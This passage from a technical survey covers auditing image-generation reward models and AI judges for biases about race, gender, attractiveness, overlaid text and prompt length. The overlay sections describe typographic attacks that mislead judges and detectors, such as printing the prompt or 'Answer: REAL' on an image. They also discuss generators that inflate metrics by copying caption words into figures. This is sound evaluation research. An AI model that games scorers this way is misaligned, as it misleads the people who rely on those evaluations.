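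The matched datasets did not reveal this problem. They vary race and gender, and PickScore showed milder racial preferences on them than HPS did. To detect the problem in advance, an auditor would have to edit clothing, for example by replacing a T-shirt with swimwear on both the male and female versions of the same person, and check whether the score changes more for the woman.

#### Asking for an unattractive face

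Mannering and colleagues ran ReNO with HPSv2.1 on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", making 5,000 images with each of three generators. They scored attractiveness from 0 to 1 with a network that agrees with CelebA's labels 81% of the time. Twenty optimisation steps raised the average attractiveness score from 0.15 to 0.87 with PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo, so the images followed the prompt less well after optimisation than before.

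In a smaller run of 300 images, which also used the prompts "a photo of a face" and "a photo of an attractive face", 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. All the faces were White before and after, so this run couldn't show a racial shift.

Fine-tuning produced similar changes. The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1's scores and a celebrity-face generator on PickScore's, and both models' faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. In the PickScore run, non-White faces often became White. This is the opposite of PickScore's overall effect in the ReNO experiment, so the outcome depends on the generator as well as the scorer.

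### Whether score differences predict what optimisation does

Several of these results agree with the tests on finished images. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest in those tests, and optimising for them made generated people White. HPSv2.1's score rose with attractiveness, and optimising for it made faces attractive. This makes it less likely that the dataset or editor caused the findings on finished images, because ReNO uses neither.

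A change in a person's apparent race or attractiveness during optimisation doesn't prove that the reward model prefers it, because the optimiser can change many things at once. When optimising for HPSv2.1 makes a face more attractive, it may also remove artifacts, improve the lighting and smooth the skin, and any of these could account for the higher score. The generator also restricts which changes are possible. If it was trained on few well-lit portraits of Black people, optimising for a scorer that rewards only good lighting could still make people White. To separate these causes, one could take the final image from a ReNO run, edit only the person's apparent race back to what it was, and score the image again. If most of the gain disappeared, race would be the likely reason for it.

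Cai and colleagues came closer to a causal test by measuring each scorer's gender gap on images from FLUX and then using the scorer to tune a video generator. They also trained two new scorers on about 2.9 million pairs of images showing the same activity and ethnicity but different genders. One was trained to rank the man higher in every pair, and the other to do the reverse. In the table, gaps are in standard deviations, and a positive gap favours men.

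| Scorer used for tuning | Gender gap in scores | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

The two custom scorers learned from the same images with the labels reversed, so the difference between 98% and 65% must come from the gender preference. This shows that such a preference can pass from a scorer to a generator, but not that the much smaller gaps in ordinary scorers cause their effects.

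The sign of the gap predicted the direction of the change in all five cases, but its size did not reliably predict the size of the change. HPSv2.1 had a gap of only 0.10 but reduced the share of men more than the scorer with a gap of 0.74 did. Another property of HPSv2.1 probably contributed. For example, it rewards attractive faces, and a generator may make a face more attractive partly by making it more feminine. The share of men could not rise much, since the untuned generator already showed men 90% of the time.

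The difference between HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 may also explain why studies of "HPS" disagree about gender, since one version strongly favours men and the other slightly favours women. Abdel Magid and colleagues don't state which version they used.

The tuning had little effect on depicted ethnicity. The published figures imply that White people appeared in about 89% of videos before tuning, and in 87% after tuning with HPSv2.0, 93% with HPSv2.1 and 88% with PickScore. The paper reports a large fall in White overrepresentation for the two HPS versions, but this appears to be a calculation error, because the baseline for "equal representation" changes with the number of groups that appear in the videos.

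### Removing a preference from the score

If a preference in the scorer causes the drift, removing it should stop the drift. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* describes such a test for CLIP-based scorers. The method trains a linear classifier to find a direction n (of length 1) in the image vectors that predicts perceived race or gender, and removes that component before computing the score:

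v′ = v − (v · n) n

Two images that differ only along n then receive the same score. When the researchers tuned SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 with filtered scores, they recovered most of the racial and gender diversity that ordinary tuning had removed, with little loss of quality or fidelity to the prompt. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation between score and race, because the researchers changed the scorer and observed the result. As with edit directions, n may also include correlated traits such as hairstyle. Removing an unrelated direction of similar importance would serve as a control.

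Mannering and colleagues adjusted the finished score instead. With S as the original score and A as the predicted attractiveness, they used

adjusted score = S + β₀ · A + β₁

and chose β₀ and β₁ so that the adjusted score depends little on A while staying close to S. They fitted the two numbers on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested them on 9,000 more. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four scorers and five generators, the original correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 and the adjusted ones from −0.01 to 0.11.

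The original correlations are well below the 0.49 to 0.68 that the same four scorers showed in the editing experiment, since ordinary generated images differ in many other ways. If attractive faces tend to be better drawn, the adjustment also removes some of the reward for good drawing. The team applied it only to finished images. Running ReNO again on "a photo of an unattractive face" with the adjusted score would test whether attractiveness caused the change, although the optimiser might exploit mistakes in the network that predicts attractiveness.

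## Adding written words and other overlays to an image

Printing words on an image changes only the pixels the auditor chooses, so it avoids most of the unwanted changes that come with editing a face, but the result is harder to interpret. Suppose the prompt asks for balloons on a beach, the image shows an empty beach, and printing "balloons" across the sky raises the score. The word may have covered a badly drawn cloud, or the lettering may have made the picture look like a poster. The scorer may also have matched the printed word with the prompt, in which case a generator could get a higher score without drawing any balloons.

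### Controls of the same size and position

To separate these explanations, the auditor makes four altered copies of each base image. All four have a patch of the same size in the same place, which is either blank or carries scrambled letters ("nlobalso"), an unrelated word ("calendar") or the word from the prompt ("balloons"). The scores here are invented:

| Version | Score | Change from the row above | What the change measures |
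|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.0 | – | – |
| Blank patch | 5.6 | −0.4 | Covering part of the picture |
| Scrambled letters | 5.5 | −0.1 | Presence of lettering |
| Unrelated word | 5.7 | +0.2 | A readable word |
| Word from the prompt | 6.4 | +0.7 | Match with the prompt |

Matching the prompt raises the score by 0.7, but covering part of the picture lowers it, so an auditor who compared only the first and last versions would report an effect of 0.4. If the words go directly on the picture without a patch, the scrambled letters become the control for the area covered, because they cover the same pixels as the words and the blank version does not.

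An unrelated word can have an effect of its own, since "calendar" may suit a beach better or worse than "hospital". The auditor can remove this by taking two prompts, x₁ and x₂, and printing the words of each on a separate copy of the same image. With y + w₁ for the copy that carries the words of x₁, and y + w₂ for the other, the credit for matching is

M = ½ [r(x₁, y + w₁) − r(x₁, y + w₂)] + ½ [r(x₂, y + w₂) − r(x₂, y + w₁)]

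Each text counts once as a match and once as a mismatch, so any advantage it has under both prompts, such as better legibility, cancels out. The same calculation separates a higher score for matching the requested style from a fixed bias toward photographs. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor takes no prompt, so M is always zero for it, but the blank patch and scrambled letters are still useful for testing it.

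The letters must also be legible after the image is resized. Lettering 20 pixels tall on a 1,024-pixel image shrinks to about 4 pixels at 224 pixels, the usual input size for CLIP, and is probably unreadable. An auditor who finds no effect should first check that the scorer can detect the word.

### Prompts that ask for words

If the prompt is "a shop sign that reads 'Bakery'", a scorer should give a higher score to an image with that word on the sign. A useful test compares the scores for the correct word, a misspelling and a different word of similar length, all on the same sign. If all three scores are the same, the scorer isn't measuring whether the sign has the requested word.

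Other prompts suggest words without specifying them. An image of a book cover or a protest march usually includes some words, so it may deserve a higher score for having them, but it doesn't deserve one for having the prompt written across the middle. It therefore makes sense to report results separately for prompts that request words, suggest them or do neither.

For prompts that name an object, the auditor can also vary whether the image contains that object. If printing "balloons" on a picture raises its score by 0.1 when the picture has balloons and by 0.7 when it doesn't, the word is substituting for the object in the score.

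### Erasing text compared with enciphering it

Many images already contain words, so one way to test the effect of those words is to erase them. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, did this with LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, more than half of which contained text. They painted over the text and measured how well CLIP matched each image with its caption. To control for the area painted over, they also painted over regions shaped like the text in other images.

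| Area painted over | CLIP score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3358 | – |
| All text | 0.2974 | 0.0384 |
| Regions shaped like all the text in other images | 0.3260 | 0.0098 |
| Only words that also appear in the caption | 0.2993 | 0.0365 |
| Regions shaped like such words in other images | 0.3341 | 0.0017 |

Losing an area of that size explains about a quarter of the drop from erasing all text and only 5% of the drop from erasing caption words. Erasing the remaining text as well lowered the score by only another 0.0019, so the match with the caption evidently mattered much more than the presence of text in general. This sensitivity is not necessarily a bias, because many of the images were posters or book covers, whose captions may properly repeat the title.

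The same study scored images that contained only a word on a plain background. The average match between such an image and its word was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. LAION-2B's creators had used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs below 0.28, so a picture of a word would usually have passed their filter. OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION-2B, gave an average of 0.368.

Even with the area control, erasing text removes the lettering and its meaning together, and it can leave a visible smear or make a picture look unfinished, as when a chart loses its axis labels. Replacing each letter with another is cleaner because it keeps the number of characters, font, colour and position the same but makes the words meaningless.

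*TikZero* (Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues, 2025) used this method on scientific figures that models drew from captions. The models write programs in TikZ, a drawing language, so the researchers could edit the text in the code. They encoded every visible string with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and turns "balloon" into "onyybba", and redrew the figures. They then recomputed CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its caption, using SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP.

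| Source of the figures | CLIPScore | After the cipher | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 41.9% |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47.5% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 50.8% |
| TikZero | 10.1 | 7.2 | 71.9% |
| People | – | – | 50.8% |

AutomaTikZ v2 receives the caption as text and tends to copy parts of it into the figure. TikZero first converts the caption into the kind of data an image encoder produces, and copies less. AutomaTikZ v2 led by 5.7 points when the text was readable, but by only 0.8 with the cipher, so most of its lead came from readable words rather than better drawing. Human raters also rated the two models similarly on how well their figures fitted the captions, at −0.18 and −0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

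A large drop in score doesn't prove that a model is gaming the metric. Figures drawn by people also lost about half of their score, as one would expect if, for example, a plot of accuracy against time has those words on its axes. GPT-4o's figures kept a smaller share of their score than people's did, and Belouadi and colleagues suggest that the model may copy too much of the caption. That is possible, but the difference is only 9 percentage points, and the share kept also depends on how well the rest of the figure matches the caption. If readable words add 10 points to each of two figures' scores, a figure that falls from 30 to 20 without them keeps 67%, while one that falls from 15 to 5 keeps 33%. Reporting the drop in points as well avoids this problem.

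The cipher also has small faults, since letters differ in width and a few words turn into other words ("green" becomes "terra"). More importantly, image generators often produce garbled lettering, which voters may dislike. A scorer trained on their votes might give images with "onyybba" written on them lower scores under any prompt, so an audit of preference scorers should also include unrelated real words.

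### The FRAME study of vision-language judges

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of overlays on models that score generated images in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*. They prompted eight general vision-language models to rate how well an image fits its instruction, from 0 to 5. They also built a benchmark called FRAME, with 100 images each of animals, people, outdoor scenes, indoor scenes and illustrations.

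The researchers changed details of the prompts before giving them to DALL-E 3, so an original prompt for three flamingos in a meadow might be paired with an image of four flamingos in a rainforest. Human raters gave the images an average of 2.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left plenty of room for reward models to score them too high.

The researchers printed three kinds of text on the images: the phrase "Reference Image", a keyword from the instruction, or the full instruction. They also drew boxes around the main objects, added black borders, changed brightness and gamma (which mostly affects the midtones), and applied a beauty filter to the images of people. The table shows their results for text and boxes, converted into points and averaged over four domains. It omits outdoor scenes, where they did not use keywords or boxes.

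| Judge | Original score | "Reference Image" | Keyword | Full instruction | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.6 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.4 | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | −0.04 | +0.05 | +0.23 | +0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.2 | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.26 | +0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.4 | +0.01 | +0.12 | +0.20 | −0.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.0 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.75 | +0.10 |
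| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 3.0 | +0.05 | +0.22 | +0.76 | +0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.7 | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.88 | −0.11 |

The full instruction raised the average score of every judge in every domain. "Reference Image" is a partial control, because it adds lettering without any words from the instruction. The two overlays differed most for GPT-4o on indoor scenes, where "Reference Image" lowered the score by 3.1% and the full instruction raised it by 44.1%, so lettering alone didn't cause that increase. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, however, "Reference Image" produced about a quarter of the effect of the full instruction. That judge may respond to any lettering, or to the suggestion that the picture is a model answer.

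The text "Reference Image" is only a partial control because it differs from the instructions in size and possibly in position. Hwang and colleagues printed it at font size 30 and the instructions at size 20, but an instruction of about 80 characters still covers roughly twice as much area. The positions may differ because they tried five for each text and reported only the most effective one. Printing the instruction for a different image, at the same size and in the same place, would have been a much better control. They could also have drawn boxes of the same size around empty background to test whether the boxes work by pointing at objects.

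Keeping the best of several settings also exaggerates small effects. If an overlay had no real effect and the results at the five positions were independent, at least one position would still raise the average 97% of the time. The team tried seven border widths, and 16 factors each for brightness and gamma, so small increases from those changes mean little. The best brightness factor for images of people ranged from 0.9 (darker than the original) for GPT-4.1-mini to 2.0 for LLaVA-NeXT-8B. The "Reference Image" result for GPT-4o is more convincing because its score fell in all five domains even at the most effective position.

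The published percentages can also mislead because some judges gave very low scores to begin with. On images of animals, the full instruction raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's average from 0.83 to 1.74, or 109.6%. On images of people, it raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average from 3.57 to 4.59, or 28.6%. The second increase is larger in points but only about a quarter as large in percent. Point increases can mislead too, because a judge that already gives 4.5 out of 5 can go up by at most half a point.

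The beauty filter had little effect. It raised the scores from four judges and lowered those from the other four, by at most 0.15 points. Mannering and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear preference for attractive faces in several preference scorers. The filter came from GFPGAN, a tool for restoring damaged photographs of faces, and may have changed little in faces that DALL-E 3 had already drawn smoothly.

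Changing the judge's prompt didn't solve the problem. When the researchers told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes, printing the full instruction on an image still raised its scores by 5.3%, compared with 5.8% before. When they asked it to reason step by step, the increase was 6.0%, and adding boxes, which had lowered scores by 1.0%, now raised them by 4.1%. The printed text also affected GPT-4.1-mini's choices between two images made from the same instruction. In four of the five domains, a set of images that had won no more often than the other set began to win more often once the instruction was printed on its images.

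### Newer judges

All eight FRAME judges date from April 2025 or earlier. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested later models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. These judges rated written answers to questions about an image on a scale of 1 to 10, before and after the researchers printed the question or its keywords on the image. On a stability measure where 1 means no change, the three models scored 0.933, 0.908 and 0.903, respectively. GPT-5.1's score of 0.908 corresponds to a change of about 0.6 points for an answer it first rated 8.

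Much of that may be noise, because repeated runs of GPT-5.1 had a variance of 0.6, which is enough to produce changes of this size without any overlay. LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained to judge answers, had a variance of 0.0 between runs but a stability of only 0.864, so its changes must come from the printed text. On average, ordinary image transformations changed the judges' scores more than the text did. The stability measure doesn't record whether the text raised or lowered the scores.

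Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, ran a test with a properly matched control, but on the different task of telling real photographs from generated images. They printed "Answer: REAL" on generated images that GPT-5.4 had correctly classified as fake, and the model changed its answer on 57.8% of them. With random words of the same length and rendering, it changed its answer on 3.9%. The meaning of printed words can evidently still sway newer models, though this test measured judgments of authenticity rather than quality scores.

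### Preference scorers

No published study appears to have tested PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward or HPSv3 in this way. The closest test of a scorer is in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026), which laid the prompt over 750 images as translucent text and measured the change in VQAScore. The average score rose from 63.0 to 70.9 out of 100 with LLaVA-1.5-7B as the underlying model, but only from 75.4 to 76.0 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The study didn't test unrelated text, so the larger increase could partly be an effect of adding any text at all.

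There is good reason to expect an effect in PickScore and HPSv2. Both use a version of CLIP called ViT-H/14, as Eyring and colleagues note. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested that network before any preference training, along with 98 others. They photographed objects next to sticky notes with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi", and checked whether the network matched the picture more closely with the object or the word. As a control, they painted over the writing in the note's colour, leaving a blank patch of the same size.

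ViT-H/14 chose the object in only 63% of the photographs with writing. Related networks trained on the same data were right 98% to 99% of the time when the note was blank, so the writing rather than the note caused the errors. Larger notes caused more errors, but they usually have larger letters, so this could reflect legibility as much as area. Across all 99 networks, handwriting lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and the same words in a computer font lowered it by 36. An audit that uses only overlays in a computer font may therefore overstate the effect of handwriting in ordinary photographs.

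Preference training could have weakened or strengthened this response in PickScore and HPSv2, depending on how voters judged images with text. The prediction for ImageReward is less certain because that model starts from BLIP, whose response to text depends heavily on its training images. When Lin, He and colleagues trained BLIP only on images with text, it found the right picture for a caption about written words 70.1% of the time, compared with 31.8% when they trained it only on images without text.

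HPSv3 is built on Qwen2-VL, an earlier model from the same family as one of the FRAME judges. Unlike those judges, HPSv3 outputs a number directly from a small trained network, so the FRAME results may not apply to it. Testing all four scorers with the four matched overlays would need no image editor and little computing time.

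## Changing the wording and length of the prompt

An auditor can also keep the image fixed and change the prompt, for example by rewording it or adding a sentence. This requires no image editing, so it adds no artifacts, but the result is easy to misread. If a longer prompt lowers every image's score by 0.5, the same image still scores highest, but a different one may if the prompt lowers only some of the scores.

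### Splitting a score into prompt, image and match

Suppose the auditor scores several images under several prompts, covering every combination. Each score then splits into four parts:

r(x, y) = m + a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y)

Here m is the average of all the scores. The prompt part a(x) is the average score under prompt x minus m, and the image part b(y) is the average score of image y minus m. The interaction c(x, y) is the remainder, which mostly reflects how well the image suits the prompt. In the invented example below, image A shows a dog with a red collar and image B shows a dog without one.

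| Prompt | Image A | Image B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog on a beach" | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| "a dog with a red collar running on a beach at sunset" | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Average | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.5 |

The overall average m is 6.5. The prompt part is +0.7 for the short prompt and −0.7 for the long one, and the image part is +0.1 for A and −0.1 for B. The interaction is +0.3 for A under the long prompt and B under the short one, and −0.3 for the other two combinations. For example, A's score under the long prompt is 6.5 − 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 6.2.

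The gap between the images under one prompt is

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = b(A) − b(B) + c(x, A) − c(x, B)

The prompt part cancels out of the difference between the two images' scores. A leads by 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 under the long prompt and trails by 0.4 under the short one. If the long prompt lowered both scores by another 3 points, A would still lead by 0.8. The image part gives A the same 0.2 advantage under every prompt, so only the interaction can change which image wins when the prompt changes.

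When two images are scored under different prompts, the difference between their scores includes the prompt part. With each image under the prompt that suits it better, B scores 7.4 and A scores 6.2, so B leads by 1.2 even though A has the higher average. In the same way, a generator tested on short prompts could beat a better one tested on long prompts. Most published scores can't be separated into the three parts, because each image is scored only under its own prompt. The parts also depend on the sample, so adding a third prompt to the table could change b(A).

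### When a shift for the whole prompt matters

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, studied the prompt part in reward models that score written answers. Their reasoning also applies to images because it uses only arithmetic.

| Use of the score | Effect of adding a constant to all scores for one prompt |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection for one prompt | None |
| Comparing two generators on the same prompts | None |
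| Fine-tuning that subtracts each prompt's average score | None |
| Comparing generators on different prompts | Changes the gap |
| Keeping the top 30% of images across prompts | Changes which images survive |
| Keeping every image above a fixed threshold | Changes how many survive |

Bradley–Terry training does not constrain the part of the score that depends only on the prompt. It compares two images for the same prompt, so adding the same constant to both scores leaves the training loss unchanged. A scorer could subtract 2 points from every image with a long prompt and still predict the votes perfectly, so a test on held-out votes would not reveal the penalty.

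But the prompt part may reflect real differences in quality, because some prompts lead to better results than others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by subtracting the average score of other answers to the same prompt from each answer's score, which left the ranking within each prompt unchanged. When they then kept the top 30% of answers across all prompts, the average human rating of the kept answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4 for all six main reward models. Without the subtraction, the kept answers averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The prompt part therefore carried useful information about quality. Even if an image scorer's average falls with prompt length, subtracting each prompt's average won't necessarily improve a data filter.

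Their results on length show why that finding would be hard to interpret. They split 356 prompts at the median length, and all 17 reward models gave lower average scores to answers to the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings differed by only 0.05, which could be chance. Part of the gap in model scores came from the answers themselves rather than from a penalty for long prompts, because substantial differences remained when every answer was scored under the same generic instruction. Images made for long prompts probably differ from images made for short ones too, so a test of length has to score the same image under both a long and a short prompt.

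### The split inside CLIP-type scorers

PickScore and HPSv2 multiply a text vector t by an image vector v, so the split has an exact form. With t̄ and v̄ for the average text and image vectors in the test,

a(x) = T · (t − t̄) · v̄

b(y) = T · t̄ · (v − v̄)

c(x, y) = T · (t − t̄) · (v − v̄)

The image part depends on t̄, the direction that the prompts have in common. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Long-Text Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that this shared direction is large. They averaged the text vectors of a large set of prompts, scaled the result to length 1 and called it V. They then wrote each text vector as t = ηV + t⊥, where t⊥ is at right angles to V, so that

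score = T · (t⊥ · v) + T · η · (V · v)

They call the first term the text-relevant part and the second the text-irrelevant part. Text vectors have length 1, and η was above 0.4 for CLIP and above 0.6 for PickScore. Because η is positive, the second term ranks images in the same order under every prompt. It differs slightly from b(y) because η, which scales the term, varies somewhat between prompts.

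The images with the lowest values of V · v looked dull and had large blank areas. Those with the highest values had rich detail and orderly layouts for the preference scorers, but showed no clear pattern for CLIP. Preference training seems to have turned a direction that meant little in CLIP into a measure of general appeal. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) similarly describes PickScore as following aesthetic appeal far more than detailed fidelity to the prompt.

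Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters with a retrieval test. They took 5,000 images with long machine-written captions and checked how often the right image scored highest for its caption. They encoded each caption either in one pass, using the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), or sentence by sentence, averaging the vectors. They trained their own scorer, Denscore, on averaged sentence vectors.

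| Scorer | One pass | One pass, V removed | Averaged sentences | Averaged sentences, V removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 42.3% | 67.9% | 16.7% | 64.3% |
| PickScore | 54.0% | 67.6% | 31.8% | 64.0% |
| Denscore | 84.0% | 87.2% | 75.9% | 91.9% |

Each caption is tested by comparing images under the same prompt, so the prompt part of the score does not affect which image ranks highest. Removing V, the text-irrelevant part, raised HPSv2's accuracy by 25.6 percentage points. So for at least a quarter of the captions, V had caused a wrong image to score higher than the right one.

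The text-irrelevant part of the reward can dominate fine-tuning because it pushes the generator in the same direction for every prompt. Liu and colleagues saw images for different prompts develop similar patterns. Lowering the weight of this part from 1 to 0.3 reduced the problem.

### Why length could change the score

The simplest reason a scorer may ignore the end of a long prompt is that its text encoder never receives it. CLIP's text encoder accepts 77 tokens, including a start and an end marker, which leaves room for roughly 60 English words. PickScore and HPSv2 are built on CLIP and have the same limit. If the software cuts off the rest, a false detail in the hundredth word can't affect the score, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the scorer doesn't penalize false details. An auditor can test for this by adding a clearly wrong sentence to the end of the prompt. If the score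 stays identical to the last digit, the encoder almost certainly never received the sentence.

Below the limit, a single detail may count for less in a longer prompt. Liu and colleagues give an example in which Denscore rates two images against four sentences about a grand building at night:

| Sentence | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Large, ornate building at night | 29.3 | 26.0 |
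| Columns, arches and a warm glow | 20.2 | 26.8 |
| Lawn with a path to the entrance | 10.5 | 15.8 |
| Grandeur, mystery and a fantastical sky | 22.9 | 17.6 |
| Average | 20.7 | 21.5 |

The images' scores differ by 3 to 7 points on every sentence but by only 0.8 on average, because the differences partly cancel. The average doesn't show that the first image poorly matches the description of the lawn.

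Averaging also strengthens the shared direction relative to what is specific to each sentence. Suppose each sentence vector has a shared part of length 0.6 and a specific part of length 0.8, and the specific parts of four sentences are at right angles to one another. In the average, the shared part is still 0.6, but the specific part shrinks to 0.8 / √4 = 0.4, so the part for general appeal is now larger than the part for the description. This would explain why averaging cut PickScore's accuracy from 54.0% to 31.8%, but only from 67.6% to 64.0% once V was removed.

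PickScore and HPSv2 normally encode the whole prompt in one pass, so this result doesn't prove that ordinary long prompts have the same effect on them. An auditor can test for it by computing η for prompts of increasing length, which takes little compute and no images. If η rises with length, the scorer's fixed preferences probably affect its scores more when prompts are long.

Newer scorers can average too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, score an image by how well a vision-language model can predict the prompt from it:

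r(x, y) = average over the prompt's tokens of log p(token | earlier tokens, y)

When the prompt asked for two cats and the image showed five, the main change was a lower probability for the word "Two". The score is an average over tokens, so if that token's log-probability falls by 2, the score falls by 0.2 in a prompt of 10 tokens and by 0.02 in a prompt of 100. This alone can't change a ranking, because averaging shrinks every difference between images of one prompt equally. But the other 99 tokens also vary a little from image to image, and this variation can hide the error. Huang and colleagues tried rescaling each token's values before averaging, but found no consistent benefit. On long prompts, a generator trained with the ordinary average scored 84.3 on a benchmark, compared with 82.1 to 85.1 for the rescaled variants.

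Part of this scorer's score also depends only on the prompt. A rare name in the prompt is hard to predict from any picture, so it lowers the score of every image for that prompt.

Training data may also matter, since a scorer trained on votes for short prompts has seen few long ones. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) argues that the original training of CLIP and BLIP, which rewards a close match between text and image, tends to penalise good images with more detail than the prompt mentions. If so, adding accurate details to the prompt should raise the score of a detailed image more than that of a plain one, an interaction between prompt detail and image detail. Preference training may have weakened this tendency, since HPSv2 and PickScore give richly detailed images high scores.

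### Separating length from content

A longer prompt usually contains more information, so an auditor needs versions of the prompt that change one thing at a time. The next example uses invented scores. Image A shows a brown dog with a red collar, and image B is a recoloured copy with a black dog and a blue collar.

| Version | Prompt | Image A | Image B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | "a dog on a beach" | 6.0 | 5.8 | +0.2 |
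| Paraphrase | "a beach with a dog" | 6.1 | 5.9 | +0.2 |
| Empty padding | "a dog on a beach, as seen in this picture" | 5.6 | 5.4 | +0.2 |
| Details true of A | "a brown dog with a red collar on a beach" | 5.9 | 5.0 | +0.9 |
| Details false of A | "a black dog with a blue collar on a beach" | 5.2 | 5.7 | −0.5 |
| True details, reordered | "on a beach, a brown dog with a red collar" | 5.8 | 5.0 | +0.8 |

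Padding the base prompt to the same number of words as the detailed one lowers the scores of both images by 0.4, so it changes the prompt part of the score but does not change the gap between them. Compared with this padded prompt, the true details raise A's score by 0.3. Compared with the base prompt, they lower it by 0.1, which would wrongly suggest that the scorer penalises accurate description. At equal length, A scores 5.9 − 5.2 = 0.7 higher with true details than with false ones, and this difference is the effect of matching the description.

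Paraphrases of the same length show how much the score moves when neither length nor meaning changes, and smaller effects should be given little weight. All padding adds some meaning. For example, "as seen in this picture" may suggest a photograph, so it makes sense to try several phrases. The auditor should match the versions in token count as well as word count. Reordering a prompt near the token limit can have a large effect because it may push a detail past the cutoff, so the auditor should report results for short and long prompts separately.

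Another control uses prompts that already exist. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored each answer under several kinds of wrong prompt:

- four prompts chosen at random
- four random prompts within 10% of the original's word count
- the four prompts closest to the original in wording or meaning
- three prompts that set a related task

For images, the length-matched version would score the dog picture under its own prompt and under equally long prompts about other scenes. A scorer that only penalizes length would give every prompt the same score, while one that uses the prompt's content should score the matching prompt highest.

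For the six main text reward models, replacing the prompt with a random wrong one lowered the score by 1.09 to 3.65 standard deviations, and replacing it with one for a related task lowered it by 1.08 to 2.55. Rewording the prompt accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in scores. When the researchers fitted the effects of prompt, answer and match together, the match between an answer and its own prompt had 4 to 18 times the effect of the answer. Image scorers may be quite different, since in the retrieval test an image's general appeal often affected HPSv2's score more than its match to the prompt did.

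Asking a language model for longer prompts is convenient, but it doesn't hold content fixed. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *MMGenBench* while evaluating models that describe images. They had a generator redraw each image from its description, then measured the result's similarity to the original. When they asked for descriptions of fewer than 20 words, 20 to 60 words, and more than 60 words, one model's similarity score rose from 0.497 to 0.548 to 0.570, and three other models also improved at each step. They caution that the longer descriptions changed both the facts and the wording, so the increase isn't an effect of verbosity alone. Models also don't reliably produce the requested length. In the main test, which asked for 20 to 60 words, one model averaged 18 and another 95.

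Their control for facts is a better template for an audit. They wrote 150 correct captions and changed one fact in each, such as a colour, a position or a count. The correct caption scored higher in 71.3% of cases, and in 83.1% of the cases where checks with two other models confirmed that the generator had drawn that fact. Paraphrases that kept the facts changed the score by only 0.007 on average. An audit of a reward model can score the original image under each of these captions, without generating new images.

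### Results with very long prompts

In *TIT-Score*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on long prompts. They wrote 200 prompts averaging more than 250 words, generated an image for each prompt with each of 13 models, and had 15 trained annotators choose which of two images followed the prompt better. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with the annotators on 12,832 pairs, excluding ties.

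| Scorer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| MPS | 47.8% |
| CLIPScore | 48.5% |
| HPSv2.1 | 49.3% |
| PickScore | 49.4% |
| ImageReward | 50.8% |
| VQAScore | 58.2% |
| TIT-Score, best version without a language-model judge | 64.1% |

The preference scorers were no better than guessing, which gives 50%. TIT-Score has a vision-language model describe the image and then compares that description with the prompt as text, which avoids CLIP's token limit.

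A CLIP-type scorer can process only about the first quarter of such a prompt, which may be enough to explain its failure. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the annotators judged only how well the images followed the prompt, while the people whose votes trained the scorers also considered appearance. Su and colleagues also found that PickScore and HPSv2 performed at chance on short captions about where objects are. A fairer test would condense each prompt to 50 words and rescore the same images. If agreement rose, length would be at least partly responsible. Moving the sentences that distinguish the two images to the start of the prompt would test the token limit more specifically.

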